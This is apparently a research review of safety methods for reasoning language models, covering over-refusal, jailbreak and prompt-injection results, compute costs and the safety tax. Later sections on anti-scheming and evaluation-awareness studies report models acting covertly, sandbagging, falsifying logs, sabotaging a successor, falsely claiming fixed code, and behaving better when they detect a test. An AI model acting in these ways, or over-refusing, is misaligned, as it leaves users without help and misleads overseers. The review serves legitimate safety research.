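The second column comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which is mainly about harmful aims that a model has to piece together from scattered fragments. The two groups' results for the original model agree, so their prompts and judges can't differ much, and the difference in their results must come mainly from the trained versions.

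Lee and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, while Wang and colleagues, who developed STAR-1, trained all the weights. Wang and colleagues' 7B model gave safe responses to 99% of StrongReject's harmful requests, but Lee and colleagues' version gave harmful responses to 48% of them. Both groups used Llama Guard as the judge. The LoRA version seems to have learned much less from the training, which would explain why it was both less safe and less prone to over-refusal. At this model size, ThinkSafe was therefore compared with a weaker version of STAR-1 than the original.

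Other comparisons on shared prompts also find over-refusal after training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests two earlier training methods, SafeChain and R2D, on StrongReject and on 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. R2D made models refuse many harmful requests but often substantially increased refusals of harmless ones. This is worse than over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, because everyday instructions rarely look harmful. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though it still caused a noticeable number of wrongful refusals in some settings.

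### Tests that miss over-refusal

Developers often cite tests of general ability to show that a method does no harm, but these tests may miss over-refusal. Jeung and colleagues tested SafePath on mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Hardly any of those questions sound dangerous, so a model could answer them as well as before and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. That would reconcile their results with the 41.2% refusal rate on XSTest.

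How researchers run a test can also hide the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports almost no loss of utility. But it explains that its utility tests leave out the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message, and are therefore largely insensitive to safety training. Results on the separate over-refusal test did get worse, which the paper describes as the only visible drawback.

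*Can we prompt our way to safety*, a small experiment posted on LessWrong, compared system prompts with safety training on two 8B models. The safety-trained model appeared much more capable than the ordinary one, but the author attributes most of this gap to a limit on response length, because the ordinary model often ran out of tokens before answering. Its over-refusal results varied widely from one system prompt to another.

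### Attackers who adapt

The Princeton study used a fixed list of prompts, so no attacker could adapt to any of the nine methods. Kim and colleagues note that earlier defences that filter prompts or outputs do well against prepared attacks but struggle against adaptive ones. The same may be true of the newer methods.

Jeung and colleagues provide a rough measure of the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. On the 8B model, their trained version of SafePath lowered the success rate of a fixed role-play attack from 82.7% to 5.7%, but PAIR, which adapts to the model's answers, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. PAIR has no information about the defence. An attacker who knows which sentence a runtime method inserts and can run the same open-weight model could do better by practising against an exact copy of the defended system.

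Xu and colleagues tested their runtime defence, which puts a risk report before the user's prompt, on DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model. They assume that an attacker can send prompts and read the final responses but can't see how the defence works. The defence worked much better against some types of attack than others. An attack that imitates scholarly citations succeeded 75% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 with prompts from AdvBench, and the lighter version of the defence cut this to 14%. An attack that builds up a story over several turns succeeded every time against the undefended Qwen model and 69% of the time against the lighter version. A heavier version, in which an agent investigates each request with several tools, reduced this only to 50% or 54%, depending on the agent's model.

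In one example from the same experiments, a runtime defence backfired. A request for identity theft methods was framed as material for teaching students. The lighter defender reported that the prompt was safe, and the protected model then praised the material as ethically sound. The heavier version, an agent, detected the criminal content and flagged or blocked the request. Xu and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, so it is unknown how often the heavier version would wrongly refuse them. The tests in these papers also omit the attacker who matters most for a widely used safeguard, one who knows the method in detail and has time to work around it.

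### Larger models and partial answers

The four main models in the Princeton study have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues extended one measurement to Qwen3-32B, comparing the hidden states of responses that ended in refusal with those that ended in compliance. As in the smaller models, the two groups were far apart at the start of the trace, closer in the middle and far apart again at the end. This is some evidence that the pattern holds across a fourfold increase in size, but the largest models are many times bigger than Qwen3-32B.

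*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports safety training on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, which it describes as the first at that scale. The method rewards safe reasoning and adds harmless prompts to the training data to limit over-refusal. The paper reports that the method balances safety and over-refusal better than competing methods. However, its tests of the largest model focus on malicious prompts and the safety of the reasoning, so they don't establish how often a model of that size would refuse harmless requests after such training.

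The Princeton test also counts refusal as the only safe response to a harmful prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give general guidance without the dangerous details where it can, and the guard models would probably classify many such answers as compliance. STAIR rewards safe answers more when they are also helpful, so this rule may make STAIR look worse than it is. A fairer test would score responses to harmful prompts by whether they give real help in causing harm, and responses to harmless prompts by whether they give users what they asked for. It would also include activation steering and methods with an outside safety scorer, such as SafeThink, neither of which Ri and colleagues tested.

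## Compute, delay and lost ability

A safeguard with good error rates can still be impractical because of the one-off expense of training, the money and delay it adds to every query, or the ability the model loses on ordinary work. That lost ability affects users who never ask for anything harmful.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a developer can reach the same level of safety either way. Training costs C once, and the runtime method adds c to the cost of each query. The two cost the same after

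N* = C / c

queries. With invented figures of $2,000 for training and $0.0004 per query for the runtime method, N* is 5 million. A developer who expects fewer queries than that saves money with the runtime method.

Which method is cheaper depends on the number of queries between model updates, because the developer may have to repeat the training for each new version. With an update every 90 days, a service with 1 million queries a day would pay $36,000 per version for the runtime method and $2,000 for training. A company with 20,000 queries a day would pay $720 per version for the runtime method, or $240 if it updated every 30 days, but training would still cost $2,000 each time.

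A runtime method also costs less if it intervenes only when something looks wrong:

c = m + t × s

Here m is the cost of checking a query, t is the share of queries that trigger an intervention, and s is the cost of intervening. If 5% of queries trigger the $0.0004 intervention and the check is free, c is $0.00002 and N* rises to 100 million. If the check costs $0.0001, N* is about 17 million, and the operator spends five times as much on checking as on intervening.

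Real training costs vary widely. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32B model on 1,000 safety examples in 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 GPUs. At a hypothetical price of $4 per GPU-hour, the 15-minute run would cost about $8. A runtime method costing $0.0004 per query would exceed that after 20,000 queries. For a small model, most of C is therefore probably staff time, data and testing. At the other extreme, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 Ascend chips to train the 671B DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o to grade the responses.

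*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for developers with little hardware. In each round, the method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses to a set of 30 prompts and moves the weights towards the better copies. This needs no more GPU memory than running the model. But a judge has to score all those responses, and the researchers have not shown that the method uses less compute overall than GRPO.

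Training can also change how much compute a model uses at runtime. A model that has learned to open every trace with a safety analysis writes extra tokens on every query, so c should be the difference in runtime compute between the two options.

### What each runtime method adds

The table below estimates c for five runtime methods. The estimates use invented prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million tokens written, and assume that a normal response, including the trace, is 2,000 tokens long.

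| Method | Extra work per query | Extra cost | Queries to match $2,000 of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Read 10 tokens | $0.000001 | 2 billion |
| Steering vector | Take 1% longer | $0.000008 | 250 million |
| Scorer on every step | Read the response once | $0.0002 | 10 million |
| Long policy in the prompt | Read 4,000 tokens | $0.0004 | 5 million |
| Eight samples | Write seven more responses | $0.0056 | 360,000 |

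The cost ranking of the scorer and the policy could easily reverse. If the trace has 20 steps of 100 tokens and the scorer rereads the whole trace so far at each step, it reads 21,000 tokens, which costs $0.0021. If it checks only the first three steps, where SafeThink has most of its effect, it reads 600 tokens. The policy gets cheaper if the operator stores the model's computations for it and reuses them, since the policy text is the same for every request.

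Ghosal and colleagues measured the delay from several runtime defences, using 100 jailbreak prompts and five models that accept images. These are averages over the models:

| Defence | Seconds per query | ASR | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Suppress the reasoning (ZeroThink) | 4.6 | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shorten the reasoning (LessThink) | 5.2 | 31.8% | 53.0% |
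| Fixed sentence (untrained SafePath) | 7.3 | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| Scorer on every step (SafeThink) | 7.9 | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink took 1% to 7% longer than no defence, depending on the model, which is a small increase for such a large drop in ASR. Suppressing the reasoning saved time but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The fixed sentence made responses slightly faster on average, presumably because refusals are short. Timings on jailbreak prompts may therefore underestimate the delay on harmless requests, where the scorer still has to process every step but the answer gets no shorter. The scorer also uses memory, which these timings do not measure.

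A constant steering vector adds no measurable delay. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 60.88 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.3-70B without steering and 60.62 with a constant vector. Adding a vector can't make the model faster, so the difference is noise. Two conditional versions took 60.84 and 61.29 milliseconds. The researchers generated one response at a time, and the delay might differ on a busy server that handles many at once.

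More elaborate steering slows the model down. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports an extra 2.40 milliseconds for each token it steers in a 1.5B model. In a 2,000-token response, that adds 4.8 seconds if the method steers every token and about a quarter of a second if it steers 5% of them.

The delay also depends on when the software computes the steering vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) compares two methods that tailor steering to a described concept. HyperSteer computes a vector once, which makes processing the prompt take more than three times as long but adds no delay to later tokens. FLAS computes the steering afresh for every token, so generation takes 1.52 times as long on a 2B model and 1.39 times as long on a 9B one. These tests used responses of 128 tokens. In a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens, HyperSteer's initial delay would hardly matter, while the delay from FLAS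 would grow with every token.

Methods that consult a second model can be much slower. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that, on coding questions, CREST took 1.3 times as long as the unprotected model and Nudging took 7 times as long. CREST consults the second model at most twice per query, while Nudging does so about 31 times. Best-of-8 needs eight times the computation to generate responses, but an operator with spare hardware can generate all eight at once. The user then waits only for the slowest response and the choice between them.

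Lost ability is a bigger drawback of steering than added compute. The Llama-3.3-70B experiments used vectors for honesty and compassion, not refusal. At the settings the researchers judged best, constant steering with the honesty vector lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points from 82.2%, and the compassion vector lowered it by about 7. Stronger steering towards compassion pushed accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. One conditional method kept accuracy within about 3 points of the original model's. The other lost 16 points with the honesty vector because it treated neutral text as dishonest and steered it too, but it lost less than 1 point on Qwen3.6-27B. Operators therefore have to retest ordinary ability for each model.

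### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary Qwen model, and trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful requests. One set, SafeChain, pairs each request with a long reasoning trace, and the other, DirectRefusal, pairs each with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

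| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

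Average accuracy fell by 7.09 percentage points after training on SafeChain and by 30.91 after training on direct refusals. Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. A likely explanation is that the model learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics.

SafeChain reduced harmful answers by about 4 percentage points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 2 for DirectRefusal. But the model trained with SafeChain still gives harmful answers to 31% of harmful prompts, so it needs further protection, which has its own drawbacks.

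The loss of ability also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because SafeChain's traces came from a related model.

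This training was harsh because the model went through the harmful requests five times, with no mathematics or harmless requests mixed in. The results show that safety training can badly damage a model's abilities, but more careful training should do less damage.

### Attempts to reduce the tax

One approach is to make the training examples sound more like the model. In ThinkSafe, the model writes the examples itself, which Lee and colleagues present as a computationally efficient middle ground. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep existing examples but have the model restate each trace and answer in its own words before training. They use the original if the new version exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task.

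They tested this on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training:

| Training examples | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, reworded | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

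Rewording recovered most of the loss from direct refusals but lowered safety by about 3 points. It helped much less with STAR-1, where even the best version scored 9 points below the original model. STAR-1's developers had found an average loss of only about 1 point on other models, so the size of the loss depends on the model and the training settings. The tests also limited responses to 5,000 tokens, which may have distorted the scores. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

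Sun and colleagues try to prevent the damage during RL. At each training step, they compute two gradients, which give the directions in which to change the weights for safety and for reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] × g_r

Here g_s is the safety gradient and g_r is the reasoning gradient. Suppose g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so following g_s would undo some progress on reasoning. The correction leaves (0, 4), which improves safety without opposing the reasoning gradient. If the dot product is zero or positive, the formula changes nothing. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it protects only the abilities that the reasoning data cover.

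On a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general ability fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The researchers describe the loss of general ability as effectively eliminated, but the average includes a drop from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The gradient correction was responsible for only part of the result. Without it, accuracy was 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500, and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench.

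Over-refusal was a larger problem. These results appear to come from a version that the researchers trained without harmless prompts, because the safety scores are identical. That version refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced the rate to 22.3%. For the 671B model, the main comparison includes one test of general ability, MMLU, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

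### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more compute to make a model safer, by letting it reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which an attacker had filled with examples where the answer was always 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many such settings, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

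In these tasks, it is clear whether an answer breaks the rules, but requests for harmful information are less clear-cut. The researchers let an attacking program rewrite such requests up to 25 times, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It often removed only the sign of bad intent, for example by turning a question about hiding a plan for self-harm into a general one about online privacy. Answering the new question may not break any rule. Extra reasoning can't settle what an ambiguous rule should allow, although it can help a model apply a rule it knows.

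Human attackers found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned more. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of compute without being told which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. This is a useful gain, but a determined attacker can make 23 attempts in an afternoon. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. One prompt did this to o1-mini, though o1-preview resisted it much better.

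*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. The software added "Wait" to keep a model going if it stopped early, and made it answer if it reached the limit. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions hidden in data, up from 35% with the smallest. On plain harmful requests, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

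Longer reasoning made things worse when the researchers judged the trace instead of the answer. The share of R1-Qwen-14B's traces that stayed free of the hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a trace of L tokens is at least

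1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance that a trace contains at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens do not all carry the same risk, but a longer trace still has more room for something harmful. This matters most when users can read the trace or the model calls tools while it reasons.

More recent results are mixed. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model, where the difference was not statistically significant. This compares some reasoning with none, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that more reasoning is better than less on clear rules. *Do Reasoning LLMs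 Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that greater reasoning effort helps models refuse harmful aims they must piece together from a long text, but it takes more compute and doesn't stop every unsafe response.

Extending a trace from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens costs as much as sampling eight responses, or $0.0056 more per query at the invented prices above. It is also slower, because the model writes the tokens one after another. At the speed measured for Llama-3.3-70B, the extra 14,000 tokens would take about 14 minutes. Some of the extra spending may be worthwhile anyway, because longer reasoning can also improve ordinary answers, whereas a safety policy or scorer usually does not.

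How much robustness this compute adds may depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that even light fine-tuning on examples of attacks would make later reasoning more effective. A developer who plans to rely on long reasoning at runtime might therefore save money by doing some safety training first.

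## Whether the disposition changes or only the behaviour

The main objection to runtime methods is that they leave the model's weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns whenever the intervention is absent or fails. On this argument, a runtime method only masks a bad disposition, while training can replace it. Measurements of error and overhead don't test this objection, because they describe the model only while its safeguard is running.

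Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60% of a set of requests on its own and to 5% with a runtime safeguard. If the safeguard fails on a share f of the requests, the overall rate is

(1 − f) × 5% + f × 60%

Random failures on 1% of requests would raise the rate only to about 5.6%, but failures are rarely random. An attacker will look for a disguise that the safety scorer misses, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the safeguard out, which makes f 100%.

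The objection is sound, but unchanged weights also have an advantage, because an operator can switch the safeguard off in a test and measure the behaviour underneath. Ghosal and colleagues tested R1-Onevision with and without SafeThink, so anyone who deploys that model knows how much of its safety depends on SafeThink. Safety training can't be switched off. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before training, but testing that copy doesn't show what remains of the old model in the new one.

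This reply answers the objection that runtime methods hide the problem, but not the objection that they leave it in place. The reply also depends on the quality of the test, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users, whether or not the safeguard is on.

### What good behaviour in a test can prove

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when test results can single out one explanation of a model's behaviour. Let θ stand for a complete account of how a model behaves in every possible situation. A test produces data D, and two accounts θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under that test if

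P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible D

The model may also detect a signal Z that partly indicates whether it is being tested, such as the typical wording of benchmark prompts. If every test prompt contains Z, a model that always refuses weapon requests and one that refuses them only when Z indicates a test will both refuse every time. Ten thousand more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them.

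To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly with rules when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt did so only implicitly. The experiment shows that ordinary SFT can produce such a model, but not that developers' safety training usually does. The dependence on Z also need not be strategic. A model could learn to refuse only benchmark-like requests because all its training examples looked like benchmarks.

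Tests can still find failures and establish an upper bound on their rate under the tested conditions. To learn more, researchers have to vary what the model can detect or gather evidence other than its behaviour.

### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, did both with two large commercial reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They describe the work mainly in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

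OpenAI used deliberative alignment with a spec about honesty instead of harmful requests. The spec forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It requires the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and escalate if it cannot follow the rules. It also rules out exceptions for unfamiliar situations and excuses such as the greater good. OpenAI taught the model principles because a model punished for covert actions might learn only when it is likely to get caught.

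The researchers trained the model in a narrow set of environments that gave it an incentive to break rules secretly. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different people had built by different methods. The evaluations also tested for sabotage, reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The settings ranged from software engineering to corporate work and strategic games.

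| Share of test samples | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Trace mentions an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, and the improvement extended well beyond the kind of misbehaviour in the training environments. A changed disposition should produce this pattern. The remaining failures were rare but sometimes serious. In some, the model never considered the spec, and in others it reasoned about the spec and acted covertly anyway. In a very few, it made up principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

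The improvement was much smaller on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In a typical case, the model claims to have improved a user's code when it has not. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why this one was smaller. The models may have recognized more of the artificial scenarios as tests, or false claims about code may often come from carelessness, which a spec against strategic deception would do less to prevent.

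In the most direct test of disposition, the researchers trained a version of o4-mini to sabotage its successor, which they called GPT-5, though the model never had access to the real GPT-5. The trained model also took many more covert actions in situations unrelated to this goal. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the sabotage, but testers who kept looking still found cases in which the model broke the principles to pursue its goal. Part of the old disposition had therefore survived, even though the model behaved much better. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers did not make the model resist the training, as a schemer that understood its situation might.

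In another experiment, the trained o4-mini received further training in capabilities such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, which undid only about 6% of the improvement. Apollo Research also noticed that the model began to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules.

### Evaluation awareness as a confounder

The anti-scheming training made both models more likely to write that they were in an evaluation. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning traces. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about evaluation and decreased when they inserted it. Some of the good behaviour in the tests therefore depended on the model recognizing that it was being tested.

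The published figures put a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement written test awareness can explain. After training, o3 mentioned an evaluation in 4.5% of samples and acted covertly in 0.4%. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of the samples that mentioned an evaluation had it not been aware of the test, its rate would have been at most 4.9%, well below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.8%, compared with 8.7% originally. Written awareness therefore can't explain all of the improvement in either model, and it explains at most about a third of it in o3. The calculation leaves out any cases in which a model recognized a test without writing about it.

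Awareness also grows without any safety training. In an experimental RL run that trained only capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. OpenAI examined this run, part of o3's training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). "Metagaming" is its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, such as speculation about hidden tests. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also had alignment training:

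| Environment | Metagaming, checkpoint → release | Misaligned actions, checkpoint → release |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the Log Falsification test, a model can falsify records to avoid a penalty. The released o3 almost never did so and rarely wrote about oversight. OpenAI could not yet tell whether it had learned to be honest for good reasons or had kept reasoning about oversight without writing it down. In the Sandbagging QA test, where the model finds out that scoring too well will block its deployment, its rates of sandbagging and of writing about oversight both got worse.

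Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a crude measure, because the effect of this awareness depends on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS. In some traces, the model treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and in others as a test of its boundaries. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the traces about ability. The researchers also inserted sentences of both kinds into responses that had shown no awareness of a test, and 10 of 11 sentences shifted compliance in the expected direction. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model more or less safe, and total mentions of testing can fall without changing the kind of awareness that matters for safety.

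It is also unclear what evaluation awareness indicates about a model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that apparent scheming in tests can come from a tendency to please researchers. Steering GPT-OSS-20B with features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features linked to scheming. If this explanation is right, some misbehaviour in tests would not occur in use, so the tests would exaggerate the problem.

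Results from newer models are no easier to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol writing that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognize fewer tests, or it may write about them less often. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation so often.

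### Conditional misalignment

A model can also pass a test because the test lacks the cue that triggers its bad behaviour, even if the model does not know it is being evaluated. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained on bad data. A model trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can behave badly on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

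The study tested three ways to prevent or repair it. Developers can mix the bad data with harmless data, train on harmless data afterwards, or change the training prompts so that they request or justify the bad behaviour. All three worked well on a standard set of eight open-ended questions. The researchers then asked the questions again with a cue that resembled the bad training data:

| Mitigation | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
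|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | User is bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer must be a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | Answer must be a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer must be a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
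| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question comes with a note about a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The misbehaviour under the cue was as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment. Asking for a Python string produced insecure code and also bad answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer who did not know which training data was bad would have little reason to try that cue.

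Inoculation prompting is the best-known way to change the training prompts. Developers add a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of bad behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. The model is meant to link the behaviour to the instruction and not adopt it in general. Deliberative alignment instead aims for good behaviour that does not depend on the prompt.

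Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against data that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time. The inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought the persona back. The results varied widely between training runs. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts with very similar wording.

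One reply is that the mitigations usually helped even when the cue was present. Later training on 10,000 harmless chats cut the rate of misbehaviour under the cue to 0.41%, removing nearly all the misbehaviour that the test could detect. Dubiński and colleagues themselves think the mitigations may be worth using if developers know their limits.

Another reply is that the experiments used small-scale SFT, mostly on responses from other sources, while large developers use RL on a model's own responses and reasoning. The researchers tested both differences with data containing obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also removed the effect of harmless prompts with similar wording. Training on a model's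 own responses helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

Training on answers with their reasoning traces lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the drop.

Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production RL setting. But those evaluations left out the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed misbehaviour that depends on it. In related work, Anthropic used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. This result is the best evidence that conditional misalignment also occurs outside toy experiments.

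Later attempts to avoid the problem have not fully succeeded. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark a "quarantine" setting for bad behaviour. Every cue the researchers tried increased misalignment, and a negated version of the prompt often did too.

None of these studies tested deliberative alignment or training to refuse harmful requests, and in all of them developers had first trained the misbehaviour into the model. The studies therefore show that clean results on standard tests are weak evidence that a model's disposition has changed. They do not show that safety training generally leaves a hidden disposition to misbehave.

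Runtime methods may have an advantage here, because a safety scorer that checks each response can catch a bad answer whatever cue produced it. Inserting text into the reasoning trace is less certain to help. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misalignment in some inoculated models, so a well-meant inserted sentence could conceivably do the same.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

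A model might behave well because its developers want it to, or because it expects a grader to reward it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two are impossible to tell apart by behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader:

1. They generate thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
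2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so the model can't simply imitate them.
3. They give both copies a task that forces a choice and compare the results.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The researchers compared two checkpoints from o3's capability-focused RL run:

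| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would look fairly honest to a tester who saw only the 9%, but its honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying logs. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 evaluations. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices between those other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to instructions from anyone.

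The method also worked on models whose training history was known. Redwood Research had used RL to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned less from the training, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

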